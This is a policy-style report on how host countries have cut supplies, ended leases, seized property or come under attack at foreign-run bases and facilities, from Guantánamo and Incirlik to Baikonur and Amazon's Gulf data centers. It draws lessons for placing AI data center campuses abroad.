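A host can also stop supplying a foreign base. Cuba cut off the water to the US naval station at Guantánamo Bay in February 1964, and Turkey cut off commercial power to Incirlik Air Base for six days in July 2016. American forces kept both bases running. At Guantánamo they brought in water by tanker and then used a desalination plant, and Cuba could not close the sea route that supplied the base. At Incirlik they used generators, but any truck or aircraft bringing more fuel had to cross Turkish land or airspace.

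### A lease with no end date

The United States governed Cuba after defeating Spain in 1898 and made naval leases a condition of leaving, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). The U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the United States and Cuba* (1903) lets the United States use the land and water at Guantánamo for as long as it needs them for a coaling or naval station, "and for no other purpose". Under Article III, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" over the area, while the United States exercises "complete jurisdiction and control" during its occupation.

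Cuba kept title to the territory but gave up nearly all practical authority inside the base, a much larger grant than an embassy or a Gulf base receives.

A supplementary agreement of July 1903 set the rent at $2,000 a year in gold (University of Oslo, *Lease to the United States by the Government of Cuba*, 1903). It exempted the base's supplies from customs duties and the ships carrying them from port fees. It also banned commercial and industrial enterprises from the leased area, so a private company could not lawfully run a data center there.

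The Guantánamo lease has no end date. Under Article III of the *Treaty between the United States of America and Cuba defining their relations* (Statutes at Large, 1934), its terms continue until both governments agree to change or end them, and the station keeps its area unless the United States abandons it. Cuba has no right to end the lease by giving notice, whereas Bahrain could give the US Navy a year's notice in the 1970s and Luxembourg can give Estonia two years' notice.

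However, neither the lease nor the 1934 treaty obliges Cuba to supply water.

### Water from outside the fence

The base had no good water source of its own because rain is infrequent there and the wells engineers drilled gave brackish water. In the early decades, the Navy bought water from Cuban railroads, which brought it to the docks in tank cars. From July 1939, a company in Santiago de Cuba piped water from the Yateras River under a 20-year contract with options to renew. The pumping station stood on Cuban land, and Cuba's government had a say in who ran it. In 1946, the Navy accepted in principle four Cuban conditions for selling the waterworks to the company, according to U.S. State Department correspondence.

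The Navy had one clear warning in 1958, when Fidel Castro's rebels, then fighting the Cuban government, burned the barracks of the Cuban guards at the pumping station. Time reported that the Navy sent a platoon of marines seven miles inland to protect the station. But according to *The 1964 Water Crisis*, a chapter in a history of the base, an independent supply did not seem urgent while Cuban water kept arriving.

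### How the base got through the first weeks

On February 2, 1964, the US Coast Guard seized four Cuban fishing boats less than two miles off an island in the Dry Tortugas, Florida. Cuba said the boats had been in international waters and demanded the crews' release, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Castro's government, in power since 1959, cut off water to the Guantánamo base on February 6.

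The base had been receiving about 2.5 million gallons of water a day and using about 2 million. The United States paid around $14,000 a month for the water. The base had about 14 million gallons in storage, enough for a week at the normal rate of use. The Navy immediately limited homes to three one-hour periods of water a day. It closed the seven freshwater swimming pools and stopped laundries, dry cleaning, lawn watering and water-cooled air conditioning. Barges went to Jamaica for water, and tankers set out from Norfolk, Virginia. Ten days later, the main facilities other than the pools were back in operation.

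Those reserves gave Washington time to decide how to respond. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara spoke to President Lyndon Johnson about 15 minutes after hearing the news. In the Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 6 February 1964*, McNamara calls the water cutoff political "dynamite" but says that "from a military point of view, we're in no trouble". Johnson asked about a blockade of Cuba. McNamara doubted that it should be the first response and preferred to announce that the base had other ways to get water, which would reduce public pressure to retaliate. If the base's tanks had been empty, the two men would have had to consider bargaining or using force within days.

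The next evening, the White House (1964) accused Cuba of deliberately breaking a water agreement made in 1938, reaffirmed in 1947 and personally supported by Castro in 1958. It referred the matter to members of the Organization of American States, which was already considering charges against Cuba. In the same statement, it announced that Johnson, who did not wait for a ruling, had ordered the base to become self-sufficient, through desalination and water shipments, and to employ fewer Cubans.

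Johnson's advisers disagreed more about the order on employees than about the water. McNamara argued that the base could be secure only if the Navy dismissed its Cuban workers, because they were subject to Castro's control. Attorney General Robert Kennedy called this an overreaction that would hurt the wrong Cubans, since most of the workers had been loyal, some for more than a generation. CIA director John McCone worried that other countries with American bases might fear the same treatment if they had a disagreement with the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). He also pointed out that without the wages, the tiny rent for the base would look much worse.

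Johnson sided with McNamara. The Navy dismissed about 250 workers on February 12 and more than 2,000 others later. It hired 700 Jamaican men to replace some of them. It also stopped sending families to the base. The Press' *Home And Johnson Meet For Talks* (1964) reported that the 3,000 dependents already there would leave by early 1966.

Castro then accused the base of secretly drawing about 114,000 gallons of Cuban water a day with suction pumps, according to Time's *End of the Water War*. On February 17, the base commander, Rear Admiral John Bulkeley, had workmen cut sections out of both supply pipes in front of 14 American journalists. The pipes were dry. Bulkeley had the openings sealed permanently, so Cuba could no longer offer to restore the water in exchange for something.

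### A desalination plant in ten months

The first part of the new plant was a working desalination unit at Point Loma, California, which the Navy obtained from the Department of the Interior. The Navy began taking it apart on February 26 and then shipped it to Cuba, where it arrived on April 15 with 600 tons of equipment. Construction at the base had started two weeks earlier, with Westinghouse as the main contractor and more than 180 people working on it.

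Time's *Ready for Anything* reported that the base would be self-sufficient by August. It took four months longer:

| Date in 1964 | Capacity added, gallons a day | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| July 26 | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| September 7 | 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| December 6 | 750,000 | 2.25 million |

The base therefore went almost six months without water from the new desalination plant. Two tankers, the *Tallulah* and the *Suamico*, covered most of the gap by carrying 293 million gallons from Port Everglades, Florida. The *Tallulah* made 39 trips, each bringing about 4.3 million gallons, roughly two days' normal use.

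The project cost $10 million, about 60 times what the base had been paying Cuba for water each year. No water company would have spent that much to replace such a cheap supply, but the US government wanted to free the base from Cuban pressure. It had no plans to leave, so it could spread the cost over many years.

Electricity was less of a problem because the base already made its own, with 17 old diesel generators. The Navy was about to replace them with two turbine generators that had a combined capacity of 15,000 kilowatts. That was enough for a naval base in 1964, but it is 1.5% of the power a one-gigawatt AI campus would need.

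The Navy let families return on Christmas Eve. Cuba had failed to remove the Americans and had lost its water payments and most of the wages its citizens earned at the base. It could never use the water supply as a threat again. The U.S. Navy says the station has been self-sufficient in power and water ever since.

### Why the sea mattered

The leased area lies on both sides of the entrance to Guantánamo Bay, so ships can reach it from the open Caribbean without using a Cuban port. The 1903 lease also lets the United States use the surrounding waters and deepen the approaches. But in 1964, the US Navy did far more than the lease to protect that route. McNamara told Johnson that American forces could impose a quarantine on Cuba at any time. Cuba had no comparable way to stop American tankers.

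Desalinating seawater takes a lot of energy, so the base went from depending on a Cuban river to depending on imported fuel. The change was worthwhile because the United States controlled the route the fuel took.

The United States still has the advantage at sea over Cuba, its host. In June 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth visited a US base in Cuba while the United States had the island under an oil blockade, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Hegseth erhöht Druck auf Kuba* (2026).

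The lease gave the United States complete jurisdiction inside the fence, so the Navy could break ground on the plant less than two months after the cut without a Cuban building permit, an environmental review or Cuba's consent. A tenant with an ordinary commercial lease might still need the host's permission to build a dock, even with ships waiting offshore.

### Turkey's order to stop work in 1975

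Turkey showed in 1975 that a host could shut down American operations without cutting off water or power. After Turkish troops intervened in Cyprus in the summer of 1974, Congress imposed an arms embargo that took effect on February 5, 1975. According to a paper in the Ford Library, Turkey told the United States and NATO that the embargo violated Article III of the North Atlantic Treaty, which commits allies to mutual aid, and Article XXI of Turkey's 1969 defense agreement with the United States. Turkey could therefore present its next step as a response to an American breach.

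On July 24, the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 against restoring military sales. The next day, Turkey announced that it was taking control of joint defense installations and suspending all American activities there. President Ford (1975) confirmed this with regret in *Statement on Suspension of United States Military Operations in Turkey*. American forces with NATO functions could stay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)-U.S. Relations*.

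General Urug of the Turkish General Staff asked the Americans to confirm that they had closed five installations as ordered, according to a diplomatic cable in loran-history.info's *Restrictions on US Military Activities Kargaburun and Izmir* (1975). An American general, Galloway, replied that four intelligence stations had stopped work. The fifth site, Kargaburun, sent out navigation signals that NATO ships relied on, and the US embassy had not learned until July 27 that Turkey wanted it closed too.

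The intelligence losses were partial. Time's *Eyeless in Ankara* reported that stations in Ethiopia would pick up satellite photographs that American facilities in Turkey had been receiving, though with poorer reception. It predicted that Turkey would ask a high price for reopening the bases, since it received only $40 million a year in aid under the bases agreement and Spain received ten times as much.

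Congress partly lifted the embargo in October 1975 and repealed it in 1978. Turkey's suspension of operations at the American stations was probably one reason, although several presidents had also lobbied for repeal. Turkey imposed the suspension without using force or seizing an embassy, over a dispute unrelated to how the Americans ran the stations.

### The 1980 agreement at Incirlik

The United States and Turkey rebuilt their relationship in the Defense and Economic Cooperation Agreement, signed in Ankara on March 29, 1980. It replaced a collection of separate bilateral arrangements and, together with the NATO status-of-forces agreement, still governs the American presence at Incirlik (Reft, *Defense and Economic Cooperation Agreement guides U.S., Turkish partnership*, 2023). A supplementary agreement extended it in 1987 (United Nations, *Agreement between the United States and Turkey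 supplementing and extending the Agreement*, 1987).

Under these terms, the United States takes part in joint defense work at Incirlik, a base that Turkey owns. Turkish commanders are responsible for overall security at the installations and for relations with the surrounding area. Each year, inspectors from the Turkish military and several ministries check that American operations comply with the agreement.

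The 1980 agreement also requires American forces to use Turkish supplies, services and labor as far as possible, and the Turkish General Staff must approve any exceptions. This is nearly the opposite of Johnson's order at Guantánamo. Buying locally makes good sense between allies because it benefits the host and usually costs less than flying everything in, but it also leaves the guest more exposed if the host stops cooperating.

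### Six days without commercial power

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of Turkey's military tried to overthrow the government. Two Turkish F-16s locked their radars on President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's plane. The government then closed Turkish airspace to all military aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight Operations Resume at Incirlik, Diyarbakir* (2016).

American aircraft at Incirlik were then flying strike, surveillance and refueling missions against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The closure stopped those flights on July 16. At about 7:30 that morning, Turkish authorities cut the base's commercial power, according to Stars and Stripes' *Power at Incirlik Air Base off for third day after Turkish* (2016). WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) reported that they also sealed off the base for several hours.

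On Sunday, Turkish authorities detained Brigadier General Bekir Ercan Van, a top Turkish commander at Incirlik, accusing him of involvement in the coup attempt. Turkey reopened the airspace at about the same time. The Pentagon's press secretary announced that coalition flights had resumed at every air base in the country (Cook, 2016, *Pentagon press secretary comments on situations in Turkey*). Another defense official later described flights over those days as "intermittent", so flights recovered more slowly than Cook's statement suggested.

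Van's arrest also exposed a weakness in the 1980 agreement, which relies on Turkish commanders to protect the base and manage relations outside it. During the crisis, the government suspected one of those commanders of trying to overthrow it. The Americans had not broken any rule, but they were inside a military site that Turkey had good reason to distrust.

The power stayed off after the airspace reopened. Turkey had cut it as the government began to move against the accused plotters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power back on at Turkish air base U.S. uses for ISIS ops*, but its reason for leaving it off was not clear. Four days after the coup attempt, American officials still did not know when or whether it would return, according to AP's *Base in Turkey used for US-led missions still without power*. The continued outage might have been a security measure, a political signal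 or a delay in a government that was arresting thousands of people. Not knowing how long it would last mattered more to the crews running the generators than Turkey's motive, because they could not tell how much fuel they would need.

Fuel crews went from 12-hour shifts to round-the-clock operations. Diesel trucks made rounds of all the generators and power plants on the base, and the two airmen in each truck took turns driving and pumping, according to DVIDS's *39th LRS fuels mission*. The base also asked for help as soon as the power went off. Sanders (2016) reported in *USAFE Airmen integrate, coordinate continuing 39th ABW missions* that more than 50 airmen came from other bases in Europe to help with generators, cooling equipment and sewage pumps.

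Commercial power returned on July 22, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base*, which makes the outage six days long, although a later Air Force feature series says eight. Photographs in Incirlik Air Base's *Incirlik Continues Operations* (2016) show that the base was receiving deliveries of food, water and fuel by then. The troops had hot food, showers and Wi-Fi throughout, but a coalition spokesman, Colonel Christopher Garver, admitted that "things are starting to get uncomfortable".

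In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*, Garver called the effect on the fighting "exceedingly minimal". He had an interest in playing it down, but his explanation is plausible. While aircraft could not take off from Incirlik, the coalition flew from other bases and used extra tankers to refuel on the longer routes, as it had before Turkey allowed strikes from Incirlik in 2015. Meanwhile, the generators kept Incirlik habitable and ready.

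It is unclear how much longer Incirlik could have run on backup power. Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base* reported that fuel could be flown in, though doing so indefinitely would be complicated, and that American officials were already planning for a possible move. After the power came back, the Air Force kept its backup generators in place in case Turkey cut the power again.

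### Fuel, routes and the value of an ally

The airspace closure did more immediate damage at Incirlik than the power cut, because aircraft could not take off even with generators running. A data center's servers could keep working while the airspace was closed, but they would stop within seconds of losing power unless batteries and generators took over.

The two controls also reinforce each other. Turkey reopened its airspace after about a day, which allowed supply flights. If it had kept the airspace closed and also stopped fuel trucks at the gate, the base would have had only the fuel in its tanks. Guantánamo never faced that combination because Cuba controlled the river that supplied the base's water but couldn't stop supplies from arriving by sea.

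Stored supplies would have covered a short cut at either base. Even without rationing, Guantánamo's stored water would have lasted slightly longer than the power cut at Incirlik. But Cuba's cut was permanent, so Guantánamo needed water tankers for months and then a desalination plant. A guest has to decide how much to spend before it knows whether a cut will be short or permanent, and the host may not have decided that yet.

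Cuba's hostility made it easy to choose self-sufficiency at Guantánamo. Johnson had no friendly relationship with Castro to protect, and he ordered the change the day after the cut. At Incirlik, the United States wanted to keep using a base less than 80 miles from the Syrian border, and General Joseph Dunford, its top military officer, publicly called Turkey an important partner on the third day of the outage. Building a large new power plant might have suggested that the United States had lost confidence in Turkey, and it would probably have needed Turkish approval anyway.

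The more important benefit of having an ally as host was that Turkey wanted the relationship to continue. American officers worked with the Turkish military to reopen the airspace and restore the power, and the 1980 agreement gave both sides channels for doing so. There is no public sign that the United States used a legal claim to get the power back.

A private operator could install fuel tanks and generators like those at either base, but it would have much more trouble finding substitutes for the Navy's tankers, the Air Force's transport planes and the other airfields that took over Incirlik's missions. Even that military backing did not deter Turkey from cutting power to Incirlik, where nuclear watchdogs claim the United States stores hydrogen bombs. The Pentagon has never confirmed or denied the claim.

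## Leased sites in Central Asia: Karshi-Khanabad, Manas and Baikonur

Cuba and Turkey pressured American bases by cutting off supplies, while hosts in Central Asia have relied more on termination clauses, rent and their own courts. Uzbekistan gave the United States notice to leave the Karshi-Khanabad air base in 2005. Kyrgyzstan gave notice at Manas in 2009, then let the Americans stay for more money. Kazakhstan leases the Baikonur spaceport to Russia under a contract with no notice clause, but it banned launches there in 1999 and used bailiffs against a Russian state company in 2023.

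### Karshi-Khanabad: 180 days to leave

From autumn 2001, American forces used Karshi-Khanabad, an air base in southern Uzbekistan, for the war in neighboring Afghanistan. On July 29, 2005, Uzbekistan's foreign ministry sent the US embassy a note. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Tashkent Asks U.S. to Close Air Base*, the ministry asked the United States to vacate the base, withdraw its troops and materiel, and end the 2001 agreement within 180 days. *Uzbeks ask U.S. to leave Karshi-Khanabad* (Garamone, 2005) reported that about 800 American service members were there at the time.

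Uzbekistan had a right to end the Karshi-Khanabad agreement. A State Department spokeswoman confirmed that either side could terminate it (Dawn, *Uzbekistan asks US to vacate base*, 2005).

Uzbek officials said that the base was always meant to be temporary and had achieved its purpose, according to Garamone. The more likely cause was a political quarrel. In May 2005, Uzbek troops fired on protesters in the city of Andijan, killing hundreds by most outside accounts. In a memo for the academic network PONARS Eurasia, Alexander Cooley writes that the Uzbek government had grown wary of American and international criticism of the crackdown. Russia also wanted the Americans out. At a regional summit on July 5, an adviser to President Vladimir Putin suggested a deadline of "several months, up to a year and a half", Eurasia Daily Monitor reported.

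In September, Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, announced that the country would end all counterterrorism cooperation with Washington, according to *Understanding the Impact of the K2 Closure* (Marten, 2005). *Uzbekistan's Closure of the Airbase at Karshi-Khanabad* (Nichol, 2006) reported that American forces had left by late November, about two months before the deadline. Aircraft can fly to another base, and the United States already had one in Kyrgyzstan.

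Cooley concludes that an overseas base will always draw the United States into the host's domestic politics. An AI company abroad would face the same risk with even less control over it. It could comply fully with its lease and still be told to leave because of something the US government had said about a massacre.

### Manas: paying to stay

The US Air Force based refueling aircraft at Manas, the airport near Kyrgyzstan's capital, Bishkek. StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research center, found that successive Kyrgyz presidents used Russian pressure and anti-American public opinion to bargain for higher American payments.

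Kyrgyzstan's new government asked for more money for Manas in 2005. Air & Space Forces Magazine cited a Washington Post estimate that the United States was then paying around $50 million a year. That figure must have included much more than rent, which was $17.4 million a year when Kyrgyzstan next reopened the terms.

In February 2009, Kyrgyzstan gave the United States six months to leave after accepting a Russian promise of $2 billion in aid, according to a news report quoted in *The US keeps coming back for more…* (2009). The two governments signed a new agreement on June 22. The US embassy's *Transit Center at Manas* says the United States would now pay $60 million a year, in quarterly installments, for use of the airport and some logistics services. The Congressional Research Service's *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* adds that the United States also pledged $20 million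 for economic development, $21 million for counter-narcotics work and $10 million for counter-terrorism. The US government had already requested or obtained most of the money for these pledges from Congress, so the higher rent was the main new cost.

Kyrgyzstan also won non-financial concessions. The base was renamed a "transit center", the agreement reportedly imposed stricter conditions on US personnel, and it needed renewal every year, which gave Kyrgyzstan a regular chance to renegotiate the price or end the arrangement.

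The payments became a political problem. After a coup in April 2010, congressional investigators examined the fuel contracts at Manas and issued a report that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kyrgyzstan* (2012). In June 2013, Kyrgyzstan's parliament voted to end the agreement in the summer of 2014, and American forces handed over the base that June.

The United States had therefore bought about five more years at Manas. This was probably a good deal in 2009, when it was sending more troops to Afghanistan and would have struggled to replace the base quickly. By 2014 it was withdrawing those troops and had less reason to pay. If a data center operator had to renew its lease every year, the host could use each renewal to make the kind of rent demand that Bahrain made of the US Navy in the 1970s.

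### Baikonur: a spaceport on leased land

Baikonur is the closest civilian parallel to an AI campus because it is a costly technical site that a foreign state runs on leased land, although the lease also allows military space programs. The Soviet Union founded the spaceport in 1955, and Kazakhstan took ownership after the Soviet collapse. Russia agreed in March 1994 to pay $115 million a year for 20 years, with an option for ten more. Kazakhstan had held out for $150 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Lease Space Site in Kazakhstan*.

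Russia and Kazakhstan signed the full Baikonur lease on December 10, 1994. They extended it to 2050 in a January 2004 agreement, which Zakonpravo.kz reproduces. The rent stayed the same, and Russia also had to spend $50 million a year on upkeep, Karnozov reported for the aviation magazine FlightGlobal.

Inflation has cut the purchasing power of the $115 million rent by more than half since 1994, but Kazakh minister Zhaslan Madiyev called the sum "completely adequate", according to Volkov in *Baikonur*. Madiyev argued that Kazakhstan's costs are in its own currency, and that it was taking back parts of the site while Russia still paid the full rent. Kazakhstan can't raise the rent alone because changes to the lease need both governments' consent.

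The lease, published with President of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Lease Agreement for the Baikonur Complex* (1995), covers the spaceport and the neighboring city, then called Leninsk. It divides authority as follows:

| Matter | Who has authority |
|---|---|
| Russian troops, civilian staff and their families on the site | Russian law and Russian authorities |
| Offenses by Russian staff elsewhere in Kazakhstan | Russia, if the offense was against Russia or its citizens, or was a military crime or connected with military duty; otherwise Kazakhstan |
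| Constitutional rights of Kazakh citizens on the site | A Kazakh court and prosecutor in the city |
| Security and public order on the site | Russia |
| Head of the city administration | Both presidents, on a Russian proposal |

The signed lease gives Russia less jurisdiction than its space agency had described in March 1994, when a spokesman said the whole complex would be "entirely under Russian jurisdiction", according to The Moscow Times' *Russians, Kazakhs Set Space Base Lease*. The lease's jurisdiction clause refers to people and does not exempt Russian companies from Kazakh courts.

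In other respects, the lease protects Russia well. Article 8 forbids Kazakhstan to interfere "directly or indirectly" with Russia's use of the facilities. It also requires Kazakhstan to ensure supplies of electricity, fuel, food and building materials at local prices. Neither Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg nor the Guantánamo lease contains such a promise. Russia pays nothing extra for using water resources. The lease does not let Kazakhstan end it early by giving notice.

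The lease's weak point is enforcement. Article 9 sends disputes to negotiation and then to a commission of the two governments. The lease provides no outside arbitrator and no further step if the commission can't agree.

### The launch ban of 1999

Kazakhstan showed early on that it could stop work at Baikonur without ending the lease. On July 5, 1999, a Russian Proton rocket blew up soon after launch, and a piece weighing about 200 kilograms landed in a village backyard. Kazakhstan banned further launches. It also demanded an investigation and part of the $12 million it said Russia owed in rent, according to Hosková's *The 1994 Baikonur Agreements in Operation* (1999).

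Russia was about to launch a cargo ship to its space station, Mir, and warned that the station might fall to Earth without its supplies. Once Russia agreed to pay the arrears and compensation, Kazakhstan lifted the ban for every rocket except the Proton. The cargo ship reached Mir four days late. On July 30, the two governments agreed that the explosion had caused no major environmental damage.

Hosková, a legal scholar, concluded that the launch ban was probably unlawful. The lease did not provide for a ban, and it forbade Kazakhstan to obstruct Russia's use of the site. Under the law of treaties, Kazakhstan could suspend the treaty over unpaid rent only if the late payment was a "material breach", and Hosková did not think it was serious enough. The ban also seemed out of proportion to a rent debt. Kazakhstan could not easily plead environmental necessity either, because it had other ways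 to respond and negotiations had already begun.

Hosková still thought the quick settlement showed that the lease's negotiating mechanism worked. It also showed that a host could gain from a probably unlawful ban. Within about ten days, Kazakhstan got a promise of payment, and Russia had no tribunal that could have ordered the launches to resume in time for the Mir flight. A data center operator would have even less time, because its losses would begin as soon as the host ordered it to stop.

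### The bailiffs of 2023

In 2023, a court ruling rather than a government ban put pressure on Russia at Baikonur. The ruling targeted TsENKI, a subsidiary of Russia's state space corporation, Roscosmos, that operates the spaceport's facilities. Baiterek, a Kazakh-Russian joint venture, had hired TsENKI for work on a new launch complex. Baiterek claimed that TsENKI had not completed an environmental assessment of the planned Soyuz-5 rocket and sued to recover the cost, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan Impounds Property of Roscosmos Subsidiary* (2023).

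Baiterek sued in the English-language commercial court of the Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone in Kazakhstan's capital. On November 8, 2022, a British judge, Lord Faulks, ruled for Baiterek. Interfax (2023) reported that the claim was for 13.684 billion tenge (almost $30 million). According to Orda.kz's *Debts or Incorrect Behaviour*, TsENKI received notice of enforcement in late January 2023 but did not pay.

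By early March, Kazakhstan's bailiffs had impounded TsENKI's property, barred the company from moving assets out of the country and ordered its head in Kazakhstan not to leave, according to RFE/RL's *Kazakhstan Impounds Property Of Russian Cosmodrome Operator In Baikonur*. Nothing like the travel ban happened under the other two leases. For an AI company, such a ban could matter as much as the freeze on equipment, since few engineers would want to fly in for repairs if a contract dispute might keep them from leaving.

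Bagdat Musin, the minister responsible for space, said the seizure covered only the company's property and not the facilities Kazakhstan leases to Russia, according to EFE's *Kazakhstan seizes property of Russian space company for unpaid debt*. This distinction helped Kazakhstan legally, because seizing leased launch pads would have breached its promise not to interfere with Russia's use of them, whereas the debt arose under a separate contract between two companies. Musin also said planned work at Baikonur was going ahead, as quoted in CentralasianLIGHT's *Parties found a mutually acceptable way out with arrest of Roscosmos property* (2023).

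The case was more closely tied to politics than Musin suggested. Baiterek was carrying out a project of the two governments, and Musin's ministry handled the Kazakh side. Orda.kz reported that Musin had also quarreled publicly with the head of Roscosmos over delays, and that some media suspected this was the real reason for the seizure. But Baiterek could have used the same enforcement without the quarrel.

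Russian officials flew in for talks that March. In May 2023, another judge gave TsENKI permission to appeal so that the parties could discuss a settlement. They reached one on June 26, 2024, and the AIFC Court (2024) set aside the original order by consent on August 28. Its two-page judgment does not give the settlement's terms. The joint project survived. In July 2026, the head of Roscosmos said that Soyuz-5 had flown and that Russia had no plans to leave Baikonur (Кузнецов, 2026, *Баканов*).

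Kazakhstan has since used the same method against a much larger foreign-run site. According to Радио Азаттык's *Reuters*, the government froze the property and vehicles of the international consortium operating the Kashagan oil field in July 2026, over a fine of nearly $5 billion. Here the creditor was the state itself. A host could similarly fine a data center's operator for breaking an environmental rule, then freeze its equipment if it refused to pay.

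Creditors from other countries can also go to court, though with less certain results. The Astana court first allowed the Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz to collect a $1.4 billion award from Russia's Gazprom, then reversed itself, according to *Kazakhstan Court Overturns $1.4Bln Naftogaz Arbitration Award Against Gazprom* (The Moscow Times, 2026). Naftogaz lost its appeal in November 2026, according to *Почему отказ суда МФЦА в апелляции «Нафтогаза» к «Газпрому» стал знаковым* (Forbes.kz, 2026).

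### Notice periods for chips that age quickly

A launch pad can stay useful for decades, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. Suppose a company installs $10 billion of chips and writes them off evenly over five years. If the chips stand idle for 180 days, the notice period at Karshi-Khanabad, they lose about $1 billion in value. Nearly 18 months passed between the first reports of the seizure at Baikonur and the order that ended the case. A freeze that long would cost the company about $3 billion, far more than a $30 million debt.

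Delay harms the owner much less if the machines can keep running. Luxembourg must give Estonia 24 months' notice, and in that time a data center could use 40% of a new chip's five-year life for ordinary work. Its operator could stop buying chips for the site the day notice arrived and install new ones elsewhere. Removing the machines could take only a few months, so a long notice period is valuable mainly if the host also promises to keep supplying power and admitting technicians until the last day.

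A short notice period is a bigger problem for a data center than for an air base. Crews could probably remove the servers in 180 days, but the company might have nowhere else to run them. The 120 days in Saudi Arabia's draft law present the same problem. The United States left Karshi-Khanabad early partly because it had other runways. An AI company would need spare space and power elsewhere to have the same advantage, and keeping them would be expensive.

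### The right to remove equipment

The Baikonur lease sets out ownership in unusual detail. Kazakhstan owns everything that stood there on August 31, 1991, and later additions belong to whoever paid for them. Russia may add equipment that it can later remove, but it needs Kazakhstan's written consent for alterations that can't be removed without damage. If Kazakhstan consented, Russia can claim compensation for their remaining value when the lease ends. Otherwise, they pass to Kazakhstan without compensation.

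On an AI campus, servers would clearly count as separable, while buildings and buried cables would not. Large cooling systems and transformers could be classed either way, so the parties should list them in advance. Compensation based on remaining book value would work reasonably well for a building, but badly for chips if the host could delay the handover, because the amount due would shrink every month.

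Russia also has a right to take equipment home duty-free, but Article 8 covers only equipment, fuel and materials brought in or out "to ensure the operation of the Baikonur complex". Kazakhstan could argue that a machine leaving for good does not help the complex operate. The clause also seems to be only a customs exemption, and the bailiffs froze TsENKI's assets despite it. A data center operator would need a separate right to export its equipment when it leaves, including during a lawsuit.

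Hosts would reasonably object that a company could use such a right to escape its debts. Shipping law offers a compromise, since an owner can usually free an arrested ship by posting security for the claim. Under a similar clause, TsENKI could have deposited about $30 million and kept control of its equipment while it appealed. A campus operator could easily afford to post security for an ordinary commercial debt. The clause would help much less against a $5 billion fine, so the agreement would also need to cap the security or send disputed fines to an outside arbitrator.

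The agreement would have to name the operating company and its suppliers as well as the guest state. Russia's government held the lease at Baikonur, but the bailiffs could still act against TsENKI, a company owned by the Russian state. A private American company would have no better claim to protection under a lease signed by its government unless the lease also covered the company's own chips.

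## The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center sites in the UAE and Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon gave up on recovering some of its customers' data. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes the strikes as perhaps the first on commercial data centers by a party to an armed conflict. Unlike the pressure on Russia at Baikonur, which came from the host's government and courts, these attacks came from a third state that had made no promise to protect the sites.

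### Three damaged sites

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions. Each region has several availability zones, with separate buildings and power supplies, so one accident should not stop them all. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

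At about 4:30 p.m. on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, "objects" struck a data center in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire, according to AWS's first description, relayed in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. The fire department shut off both the mains power and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes*. The firefighters had good reason to do this, but it shows that local emergency services can shut down a site even when it has its own generators and full fuel tanks.

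By the next day, AWS had confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had come down near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and in some cases water from firefighting caused further damage. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates, lists two of the three UAE zones as "significantly impaired". The third was working normally, though some services there depended on the other two.

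The failures affected some of AWS's most basic products, including rented computers (EC2), file storage (S3) and a database service (DynamoDB), as well as the console that customers use to manage their systems. People in the UAE could not use some banking and food-delivery apps. Because many other services rely on storage and databases, AWS tried to restore these with software changes before it had repaired the buildings. It also advised customers to restore their backups in other regions and suggested the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific.

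### From disruption to permanent loss

Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again on March 23, The National (2026) reported, and Amazon asked customers to keep moving their work elsewhere. On April 1, another attack caused a fire at the Bahrain site, according to Network World's *Amazon Middle East datacenter suffers second drone hit* (2026). The loss of a second zone that month took the whole region offline.

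On April 30, AWS said repairs in both countries would take several months, and it suspended billing there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. The database company MongoDB told customers that their systems in Bahrain could not run, move or use their backups there, and said in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that it had no way to recover data stored only in that region.

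AWS also concluded on September 15 that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone the drones had hit. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that work was continuing on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had been running normally on March 2. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, about nine months after the region went offline.

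AWS said the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. Separate zones protect well against accidents, which rarely hit several buildings at once, but an attacker can target more than one. Most customers used backups or data they could still reach to move before the losses became permanent. Customers who had kept their only copy in Bahrain lost their files, and the country's 2018 cloud law could at best have settled which courts had authority over that data.

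### Iran's reasons and its list of targets

Iranian state television said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. It is hard to see how an attack would reveal that role. According to Haranas, the IRGC also said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, which is a more plausible motive. It is still unclear whether the first drone in Bahrain was aimed at the data center or at something nearby.

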